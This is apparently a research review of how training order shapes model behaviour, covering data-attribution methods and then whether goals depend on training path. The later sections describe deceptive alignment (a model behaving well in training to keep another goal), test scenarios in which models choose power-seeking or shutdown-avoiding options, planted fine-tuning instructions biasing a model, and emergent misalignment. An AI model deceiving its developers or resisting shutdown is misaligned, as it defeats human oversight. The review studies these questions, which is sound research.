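| Curvature | Share of an earlier push that survives | Build-up during the segment | Damped influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Practically 0 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
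| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns are similar, so SOURCE with a single segment is roughly an influence function. Its damping, $1/(\eta K)$, follows from the length of training, whereas users of influence functions have to choose the damping themselves. With several segments, SOURCE shrinks an example's build-up in each segment by the survival factors of all later segments, then adds up the results. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints grouped into three equal segments, which took about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same curvature approximation.

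Bae and colleagues also tested SOURCE on training in two stages. In one test, a small network learned handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. In another, they fine-tuned an image classifier on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then on art paintings. They removed data from the first stage and took the queries from the second. Influence functions can't separate the stages, so they pooled the two data sets for that method. SOURCE did better than the other methods in these tests, and usually did so even when it used a single run and the other methods averaged their scores over ten.

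These results are good evidence that a few checkpoints can help recover causes from an earlier phase of training, because Bae and colleagues checked the predictions by retraining. But they averaged the outcomes over 20 retrainings per subset, so the tests measure the recipe's average behaviour, not any one model's. SOURCE also treats an example's position within a segment as random, so it can distinguish the first stage from the second but not the first batch of a stage from the last. Its approximation of curvature is never negative, so it allows a push to shrink or persist but not grow, and it would miss an early push that later training amplified.

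### Differentiating through every step

According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolled differentiation by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, extended it to an image classifier trained from scratch and to the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, although the fine-tuning changed only small matrices added to the model. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the list of weights of all the training examples, each of them 1 in the original run, and let $f(\mathbf{w})$ be the behaviour that results. MAGIC computes the exact gradient of $f$ with respect to these weights and predicts

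$$\hat f(\mathbf{w})=f(\mathbf{1})+\nabla f(\mathbf{1})^\top(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{1}).$$

Removing examples changes their weights from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is minus the sum of their entries in the gradient. If three removed examples have entries of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, the predicted change is −0.04.

The calculation goes backwards from the end of training, like the one by Hara and colleagues, but also tracks the running averages of optimisers such as AdamW. It saves memory by storing only some intermediate states and recomputing the others. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so a thousand queries would require as much as several thousand training runs.

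To test MAGIC's predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the data and retrained with the same starting parameters and data order. When they removed 1 per cent of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The best existing method reached 0.25 for the classifier, and none beat random guessing for Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the other methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. Because MAGIC extrapolates linearly, its accuracy declined as the removals approached 20 per cent.

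The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which are designed to predict the average over many seeds rather than the result of one run. Removing random subsets is also an easier test than removing every document on one topic, where the individual effects could all point in the same direction.

In Jordan's experiment, changing one weight by 0.1 per cent altered about as many predictions as a new seed did. MAGIC probably still achieves a correlation of 0.96 because it requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights produces only a small change in the gradient of $f$. Doubling a small change in weight should then roughly double its effect. The two-basin model is not smooth, because its result jumps when the decisive example's weight falls below half. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard recipes are not smooth either. Engineers can often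 find a smooth variant, but this takes work and changes the recipe whose results they wanted to explain.

One simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. MAGIC then gives no score to the data from those steps. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances had the most effect at the start of training, so the workaround leaves out the period when a decisive cause is most likely.

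### Decomposing the path exactly

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, use the whole run for a different purpose. They divide the finished model's output into contributions that add up to it exactly:

$$f_{\theta_N}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)-\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\sum_{k}\phi_s^{\text{test}}(x)\,\phi_s^{\text{train}}(x_k)-\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\phi_s^{\text{test}}(x)\,r_s.$$

Here $\phi_s^{\text{train}}(x_k)$ is training example $x_k$'s share of step $s$, including what remains of its earlier gradients in AdamW's running average, and $r_s$ is the share due to weight decay. The factor $\phi_s^{\text{test}}(x)$ is the gradient of the output, averaged along the straight line between the parameters before and after the step.

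This average makes the decomposition exact. If the output is $\theta^2$ and a step takes $\theta$ from 1 to 0.5, the gradient at the start is 2, which predicts a change of −1. The average gradient along the step is 1.5, which gives the true change of −0.75. Eichin and colleagues approximate the average by taking gradients at 100 points along each step, and this reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With ten points, they matched only 74.8 per cent of one transformer's answers.

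The contributions can be grouped by training example, step or layer. But an exact account of how the output built up does not show what would have happened without one of the contributions, because removing an example would also change the later steps. Eichin and colleagues say they did not design the method for causal explanation. In their tests, its scores predicted the effects of removing data about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, and none of the methods did well.

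The decomposition was more informative about grokking. Eichin and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 113. It had nearly memorised the training examples by step 800 but did not reach full test accuracy until step 1,939. The output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The middle layers then became more influential, and after that the output layer's influence peaked a second time. The input embeddings, which turn the numbers into vectors, became important only while the general solution was forming. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers first learned a useful representation of the sums and that the outer layers then aligned with it. This adds detail to the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described.

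To test the idea, they copied the attention layer and the first linear layer from the finished network into an otherwise random network. The new network generalised within 200 training steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Layers copied from step 1,539 also led to rapid generalisation, with slightly lower final accuracy. The parts a network already has can therefore change how it learns the rest. The evidence for this comes from the transplant, which is an intervention, and not from the decomposition.

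Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Attention layers contributed more after that. But the original steps between the checkpoints were not available, so they simulated one new step at each checkpoint. The results therefore describe how the model would have learned at those points, not the effects of the documents it saw.

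### The optimiser, the learning rate and the remaining steps

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of these methods into three kinds: mismatches between the formula and the training procedure, approximations such as linear extrapolation, and small random differences introduced by the hardware. The hardware errors were small in the paper's tests, although Ootani's experiments show that rounding can determine whether a network groks.

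The most serious mismatch was the optimiser. The unrolled formulas of Hara and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assume plain gradient descent, not AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and divides each step by the square root of the second average. Deleting an example therefore changes how much the other examples in its batch and in later batches change the parameters. Deng and colleagues' version, AdamW-influence, tracks the example's effect on the parameters and both running averages together, which takes about three times the computing resources.

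They compared the two versions with real deletions from the original run. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates reported for each model.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
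| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser always helped, but the learning rate mattered as much. A higher rate makes each step longer, so the linear approximation is less accurate at every step, and these errors accumulate over the remaining steps. For examples near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the digits. The ranking was worse for earlier examples, which matter most for path dependence.

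The best figures in the table come from very short runs of fewer than 100 steps each. The digit networks trained at the lowest learning rate had hardly changed by the end, because 78 steps of AdamW at that rate move a parameter by only about 0.0008. The method was therefore most accurate for the networks that training had changed least.

Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. On the digits, the estimate's rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help investigators decide which scores to distrust. They did not test MAGIC, which uses an exact derivative. This avoids the optimiser mismatch and the need to approximate curvature, but it still extrapolates in a straight line.

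### A full run and short windows

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on much longer runs, training language models from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. The models saw problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems in this unseen order.

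The full training run for a model with 86 million parameters had 30,518 steps. As the calculation worked backwards, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over the whole run, even 0.4 per cent compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, far above the largest number that the 32-bit format can hold, so 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Scores for the earliest data are the most likely to be lost, because the backward calculation reaches that data last. A derivative that large also can't describe the effect of actually removing data, because two trained models never differ by nearly that much.

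Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then capped the derivative as they propagated it backwards, which removed the overflow without changing the trained model. The LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each figure is based on only 12 subsets, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7. The test therefore can't show whether the scores are trustworthy or worthless.

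Short windows worked much better. For a model with 152 million parameters, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues took four checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps from each on new data, and scored only the data in those steps. They checked the scores by removing 48 random subsets, each 1 per cent of the data, and retraining from the checkpoint.

| Stage | Test problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
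|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appeared | 0 | 0.991 |
| As it appeared | 17 | 0.863 |
| As it developed | 89 | 0.992 |
| Once it was present | 174 | 0.991 |

A baseline that used only the dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint did far worse. It scored 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the larger model's windows, and between −0.08 and 0.10 on four of the smaller model's. Its ratings did not predict the results of retraining, but they would have misled an investigator who judged them by plausibility, because they rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful.

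For the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps. It fell to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Longer windows are not the only problem, because the LDS was also close to zero with 64 blocks per step. The number of steps changed along with the batch size in these tests, so the tests don't separate their effects.

The successful windows explain less than their scores suggest. They were new continuations that used larger batches than the original run, and the scores measure each block's effect at the end of the window, not on the finished model. Within a window, the model solved only a few more or fewer problems, so the scores explain small reductions in loss. Most of the improvement in accuracy came later.

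Another experiment shows how a window can miss an early cause. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained one model on web text and another on computer code, with no arithmetic in either, and then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained first on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the one trained first on web text solved 26. Scores from short windows during the arithmetic phase had an LDS of 0.995 and 0.996, and for both models the most influential data were worked examples. Though accurate, the scores could not explain the difference between the models, because its cause came before the windows began.

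Part of that difference was probably due to how fast the models learned. In a separate test, both models continued training for 600 steps from checkpoints just before they began to improve, with some of the data removed at random. The averages were 160.5 for code and 129.5 for web text. The two models had been trained on different data, so the comparison shows the effect of earlier data, not of order alone.

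### Explaining one run or the recipe

Ilyas and Engstrom separate the error that a better attribution method could remove from the error that comes from the seed. Let $\hat f(\mathbf{w})$ be the prediction for a changed data set and $f(\mathbf{w})$ the result of one random retraining. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(\mathbf{w})-f(\mathbf{w}))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\hat f(\mathbf{w})-\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(\mathbf{w})-\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

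Suppose retraining without a document gives an output of 1 for half the seeds and 3 for the others. The best prediction is 2. It has no reducible error, but its squared error is still 1. Holding the run fixed removes this remaining error.

A perfect method for single runs would also explain the training recipe, since an investigator could average its predictions over many seeds. But an investigator who knows only that the average is 2 can't tell which runs would end at 1 and which at 3. Distributional attribution would describe the spread of outcomes, but it would not identify the outcome for a particular model.

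The average effect of removing an example may not be the right guide even to the training recipe. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so their average effects are equal. Someone who plans to train once would usually gain more by removing the first, but someone who trains many times and keeps the best model would gain more by removing the second.

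Panda and colleagues also show how much influence scores can depend on the run. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One image had a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected different examples when the data order changed.

Their alternative, f-INE, measures influence with a statistical test. Ideally, an investigator would train many models with an example and many without it, then measure how well a test can distinguish the two groups. If the best test misclassifies 16 per cent of the models in each group, the score is about 2. Because that much retraining would take too much computation, f-INE instead compares gradients from batches with and without the example at many points in a single run.

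When Panda and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64 per cent less between seeds than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. They had planted instructions in the fine-tuning data to make the model more negative about Joe Biden. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of these instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS.

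Consistency is useful for deciding which data to keep for future runs, but it doesn't make a score accurate. A method that ranked documents by length would be perfectly consistent. The theory behind f-INE assumes that training consists of many nearly identical steps, each with a small effect. A single early step that decides the outcome doesn't fit that assumption, and one run can't show how often other runs would have had a different outcome.

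The arithmetic study shows that scores can differ between runs without being wrong. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping. Rank correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.09 between the windows, and from 0.00 to 0.08 between runs with different seeds. Yet within their own runs, scores from most of these settings predicted retraining well. A block could therefore matter a great deal in one run and hardly at all in another.

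Averaging such scores to explain the recipe would take a lot of computing. If the scores from any two runs had a correlation of 0.05, an investigator would have to average about 80 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the recipe's true average scores. Using MAGIC, that would usually take as much computing as 240 to 400 training runs for one query.

Patterns for whole families of data were more stable. As the skill appeared, worked examples and single facts had 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of the 5 per cent of blocks with the most helpful scores, and they were equally common among the 5 per cent with the most harmful scores. This pattern recurred across seeds, settings and model sizes, so it reflects something about the recipe. It shows which kinds of data the model was sensitive to, but not whether they helped overall.

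The average score of each family was close to zero because its helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled, so adding up the scores would have suggested that no family mattered much. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed all the worked examples and trained for eight passes through the remaining data, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. Removing the single facts reduced the number solved to 126. The four arithmetic families ranked the same by damage as by share of the most helpful blocks, although this would happen by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so part of the damage from removing them may come from losing the format rather than the arithmetic.

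Scores for individual items don't always vary this much. In the experiment with tables of data, Bouadi and colleagues compared rankings of the 5,000 tasks across different seeds and checkpoints. The average correlation was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Grouping the tasks by how the software generated them raised these figures only slightly, to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Some of the agreement may come from comparing checkpoints, which could be more alike than separate runs. The position of any single appearance also probably mattered less in this experiment, because the model saw each task about 24 times on average. The arithmetic models saw each block only once or twice in a window.

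## Do a model's goals depend on the path of its training?

Goals are harder to measure than the arithmetic ability in the previous section, where a model either solved a problem or failed it. Models with different goals can give the same answers in every test. A practical definition of a goal is a disposition that steers a model's choices in the same direction across varied situations. For example, a model with the goal of avoiding shutdown would tend to pick options that keep it running, whether it was writing code, planning a project or giving advice.

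By this definition, a changed answer on one test is weak evidence of a changed goal, because the question's wording or an irrelevant cue may have caused it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way to the target, the agent fetched the key and reached the target every time. The key still influenced the agent's behaviour when there was no door and the key was useless. Someone who saw the agent go to the key once couldn't tell whether it was pursuing the target or reacting to the key.

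An occasional lapse is also compatible with a stable disposition. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses an idealised Bayesian learner that acquires a rule of conduct from $n$ observations. Reversing the disposition takes about $n$ contrary observations, but the median time to the first violation grows only as $\sqrt{2n\log 2}$. With $n=10{,}000$, a reversal takes about 10,000 contrary observations, while the median time to the first violation is about 118 steps. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether language models follow a similar pattern.

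### Hubinger's argument under high path dependence

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives the best-known argument about path dependence and goals. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because good behaviour helps it keep some other goal. Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then do equally well:

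- An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has a different goal, and serves the developers' objective only as a means to it.

Models with different goals can behave identically in training, so which one results depends on the biases of the training process. Hubinger works through the consequences of high and low path dependence separately.

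Under high path dependence, the order in which a model learns things affects its goals. Early in training it picks up proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right edge of the screen learned to go right. If training perfected the proxies before the model understood that it was in training, deception would bring no further improvement, and the model would stay internally aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because each improvement to a proxy brings less benefit than the last, and most early gains come from learning how the world works. The model would therefore come to understand the developers' objective while its proxies were still poor.

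Gradient descent could then improve performance in two ways. It could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what the developers want, but the pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling, for example, has an inexact pointer to its mother, because it follows the first thing it sees, which is the wrong target if a human raised it. Gradient descent could instead extend the proxies into long-term goals. A model that pursues coins far into the future has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so all of its knowledge about the developers' objective improves its behaviour. Hubinger considers this a small change with a large and immediate benefit.

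After that change, the proxies have "essentially crystallized". Any long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour, so nothing in training except regularisation would correct the model's goal, which an accident of early training would have set permanently.

A crystallised goal would be hard to explain from the final parameters. If changing the goal leaves the training loss unchanged, the goal lies in a flat direction, like $a-b$ in the earlier two-parameter model. An influence function would therefore assign a score near zero to the early examples that set the goal, however decisive they had been.

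### The argument under low path dependence

When path dependence is low, the general biases of training determine which solution every run reaches. Hubinger considers biases towards simple algorithms and towards fast ones.

For simplicity, Hubinger pictures a model as a body of knowledge about the world, a procedure for planning and an objective. All three kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the objective. An internally aligned model needs a full description of what the developers want, which may be very complex. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Hubinger measures the difference in bits, and each extra bit halves a model's prior probability. A 10-bit disadvantage would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the aligned model. He doesn't know whether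 the true figure is closer to 10 bits or 10,000.

A bias towards speed would favour aligned models, because a deceptive model has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its goal. But Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on such a bias. In one set of translation experiments, the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalised worst.

Hubinger concluded that deception was the more likely result whether path dependence was high or low, and he leaned slightly towards low. Path dependence therefore matters less to his forecast than to explaining why a particular model has the goal it does. If path dependence is high, the cause is an event early in that model's training, and if it is low, the cause is a bias shared by every run. He called the talk a simplified story and expected real models to be a mixture of the three kinds.

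### Objections to both versions

In the comments under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Robert Kirk disputed the central step of each version. He doubted that extending a proxy into a long-term goal is a small change, because the model must first be able to plan over long periods. Some proxies also make sense only at a particular time, such as "start wrapping up" near the end of a task. Alignment needs less long-term planning ability, so a model might become aligned earlier in training.

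Kirk also questioned whether there would be a gap between the model's understanding of the developers' objective and its proxy goals. A model would learn the details of that objective mainly because using them as targets improves its performance. Its goals and its understanding would then improve together, so becoming deceptive would bring no sudden gain.

His objection to the simplicity argument is the most damaging one. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe what the developers want and 20 to describe a desire for coins. A deceptive model that wants coins seems 980 bits simpler than an aligned one, but it must also contain the 1,000-bit description in its knowledge of the world, or it couldn't satisfy the developers during training. An aligned model could use that same description and add a short pointer to it. It isn't obvious whether that pointer would be shorter than the description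 of the desire for coins.

Both versions largely leave out where the training data come from. In ordinary pretraining, the model's predictions don't affect which document comes next, but in reinforcement learning its actions produce the experience it learns from next. An agent that always goes right may never find a coin on the left, so an early habit can remove the evidence that would have corrected it. Path dependence should therefore be stronger when a model's behaviour shapes its later training data. Hubinger disagrees in his talk, saying that learning from such data basically does not change the argument. But posting as evhub, he gave rough odds of 90 per cent that reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive alignment if scaled up without limit, compared with 70 per cent for language modelling.

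Most direct evidence about language models comes from training on fixed data. The studies below measure stated choices, opinions and preferences, and none tests whether a model is deceptively aligned. They can still show whether the timing of training data affects dispositions.

### Alignment data early and late in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a stage called midtraining. For some models, about 1 per cent of the data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Each scenario appeared in eight formats, to reduce the effect of wording. The table shows how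 often the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios matched by synthetic documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI changed a model's choices in scenarios they did not cover, as one would expect if they had instilled a disposition. The documents about misaligned AI had no such general effect.

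Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. The effect of the documents about aligned AI persisted. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on those documents chose badly in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The effect of the documents about misaligned AI reversed, leaving that model better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

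To study timing, they also trained models that read the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final stage that made up about 1 per cent of training. Both groups read the same 500 million synthetic tokens, so their data was nearly equal, although the final stage added another billion tokens of training in total. Before post-training, later documents had a larger effect. After post-training, the pattern was less clear. Models that had read about aligned AI throughout training chose badly in 13.2 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent for those that had read about it only in the final stage. However, the models trained on these documents throughout had read about ten times as many synthetic tokens.

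Each condition had only one training run, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The difference between 13.2 and 15.2 per cent could therefore be due to the random seed. The much larger difference between 9 and 34 per cent is good evidence that the content of pretraining data matters, but it isn't evidence about whether the order matters.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, instead varied when the intervention began. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models were trained on safe text alone for the first 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, after which the researchers added harmful material that they had rewritten with warnings or turned into refusals. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

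With ordinary sampling, the models that started after 20 or 60 per cent complied with the fewest harmful requests. Timing still made a difference after further training on harmless maths problems, which often weakens safety behaviour, and a start at 20 per cent was then best. But with a search method that discarded answers the model itself flagged as potentially harmful, starting at the beginning was best. Because the best timing depended on how the researchers generated the answers, it is hard to conclude that timing changed an underlying goal.

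An earlier start also meant more safety data. Sam and colleagues point out that the model with the most safety data was not always the safest, so the amount can't be the only factor unless a middle amount is best. Their five seeds changed the sampling of answers, not the pretraining. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the amount of data or from variation between pretraining runs.

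Differences in late pretraining can also stay hidden until a later stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took one checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter model and trained two branches from it for a final 500 million tokens, one on web text and the other on safety data. Both branches then had identical post-training, with three seeds. They matched on instruction following, refusals and general ability after the first stage of post-training, but diverged during preference training. Because the branches were trained on different data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but it does show that a test between stages can miss an effect of earlier training.

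### Values across the stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The model then goes through preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked a model's values through both stages. For each of 11 topics, such as immigration, they asked the model 50 questions, sampled five answers to each and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They averaged these classifications to measure the model's value on that topic. The average is more reliable than a single answer, but it covers only situations in which someone asks for an opinion.

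Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the values of the four Llama and Qwen models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first 9 per cent of the stage. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The results differed because about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

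Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference optimisation rarely changes these values. That is a little strong for their results, because one preference method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. But most changes were smaller, and the usual preference data provided little training signal for changing the values, because the better and worse answers differed mainly in style and seldom in the position they took.

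When researchers trained models on pairs of answers that took opposite positions, the result depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) hardly changed it. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. Early values can therefore persist because engineers chose a method that preserves them.

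Supervised fine-tuning always came first, so this is not yet evidence about the effect of order. Fine-tuning may have had the larger effect because of its data or method. The comparisons are also between models, data sets and algorithms, not between random seeds.

Preserving part of the previous model doesn't by itself make order matter. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this for an idealised form of preference training. Let $\pi$ be the model before training on data source $i$ and $\pi'$ the model afterwards. For any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$,

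$$\log\frac{\pi'(y_1\mid x)}{\pi'(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}+\Delta_i(x,y_1,y_2),$$

where $\Delta_i$ depends only on the source. If one source adds 2 to this quantity and another subtracts 1, the total change is +1 in either order. The proof assumes that each stage reaches the exact optimum for unlimited data. Real training stops after a limited number of steps.

In practice, the order of the training stages seems to matter. *OrthAlign* (2025) trained a model for harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders, using a method designed to keep the two from interfering with each other.

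| Order | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

Each quality scored higher when its training came last, and helpfulness differed by 9 points, although the paper treats the similar averages as a sign that the method is robust to order. The data were equal, so the difference looks like a timing effect, but more mixed training at the end might remove it.

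*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows why such a comparison needs several runs of each order. The researchers compared two models, one for each order of the last two training stages. The gap between them was 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread among three seeds of one order. The researchers still don't attribute the gap to order, because it isn't known how much the other order would vary between seeds. Changing only the seed moved the share of answers that the scoring software couldn't read from 1.8 per cent to 7.2 and 9.3 per cent.

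### Preferences that pass through unrelated numbers

Subliminal learning is a more surprising sign that a model's starting point matters. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference. The preference did not transfer between models with different starting parameters. According to their theory, when the two models start from the same parameters, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student in a similar direction to the teacher.

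Later studies disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student must share the teacher's arbitrary internal links between numbers and preferences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen student chose tigers 8.4 per cent of the time before learning from an OLMo teacher that preferred them, and 2.6 per cent afterwards.

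In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the possible causes. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, including some that shared starting parameters but not data order. The public models that were supposed to share data order but not starting parameters turned out to have the same starting parameters, so the team retrained two models themselves. They also tested OLMo models with 1 billion parameters, some of which were trained on different datasets.

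The table gives the share of students whose preference rose above that of every control student, and the median rise among them in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo.

| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
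| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so transfer doesn't require a shared start. A shared start made transfer much stronger in Pythia, but in OLMo it helped only when the data matched too. In a second set-up, in which students learned from the teacher's full word probabilities, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

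Pythia models that started from the same parameters but trained on the same text in different orders were less able to pass preferences to each other than copies of one model were, which is a direct effect of data order. The evidence covers thousands of student runs but only a handful of pretrained models. Tang and colleagues measured preferences immediately after the student's training, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students' general language ability had suffered.

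The effect of the same fine-tuning data also depended on when in pretraining the student's checkpoint was saved. With number sequences, Pythia checkpoints transferred preferences only weakly until late in pretraining, when transfer increased sharply. The timing of this increase differed between runs. A checkpoint could also be better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one.

An animal preference acquired this way may not count as a goal, because it can depend on one sentence of the prompt rather than steering choices across varied situations. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. In one setting, 50.4 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers named a wolf when the system prompt introduced it as Qwen, as it had during fine-tuning. With no system prompt, the figure was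 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent before fine-tuning.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full training in Pythia. LoRA is therefore not necessary in every model, but the training method can determine whether the effect appears.

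### When misalignment appears in fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a broader change than an animal preference. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It did so in 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions they selected afterwards, and in 6 per cent of its answers to the 48 they had chosen in advance.

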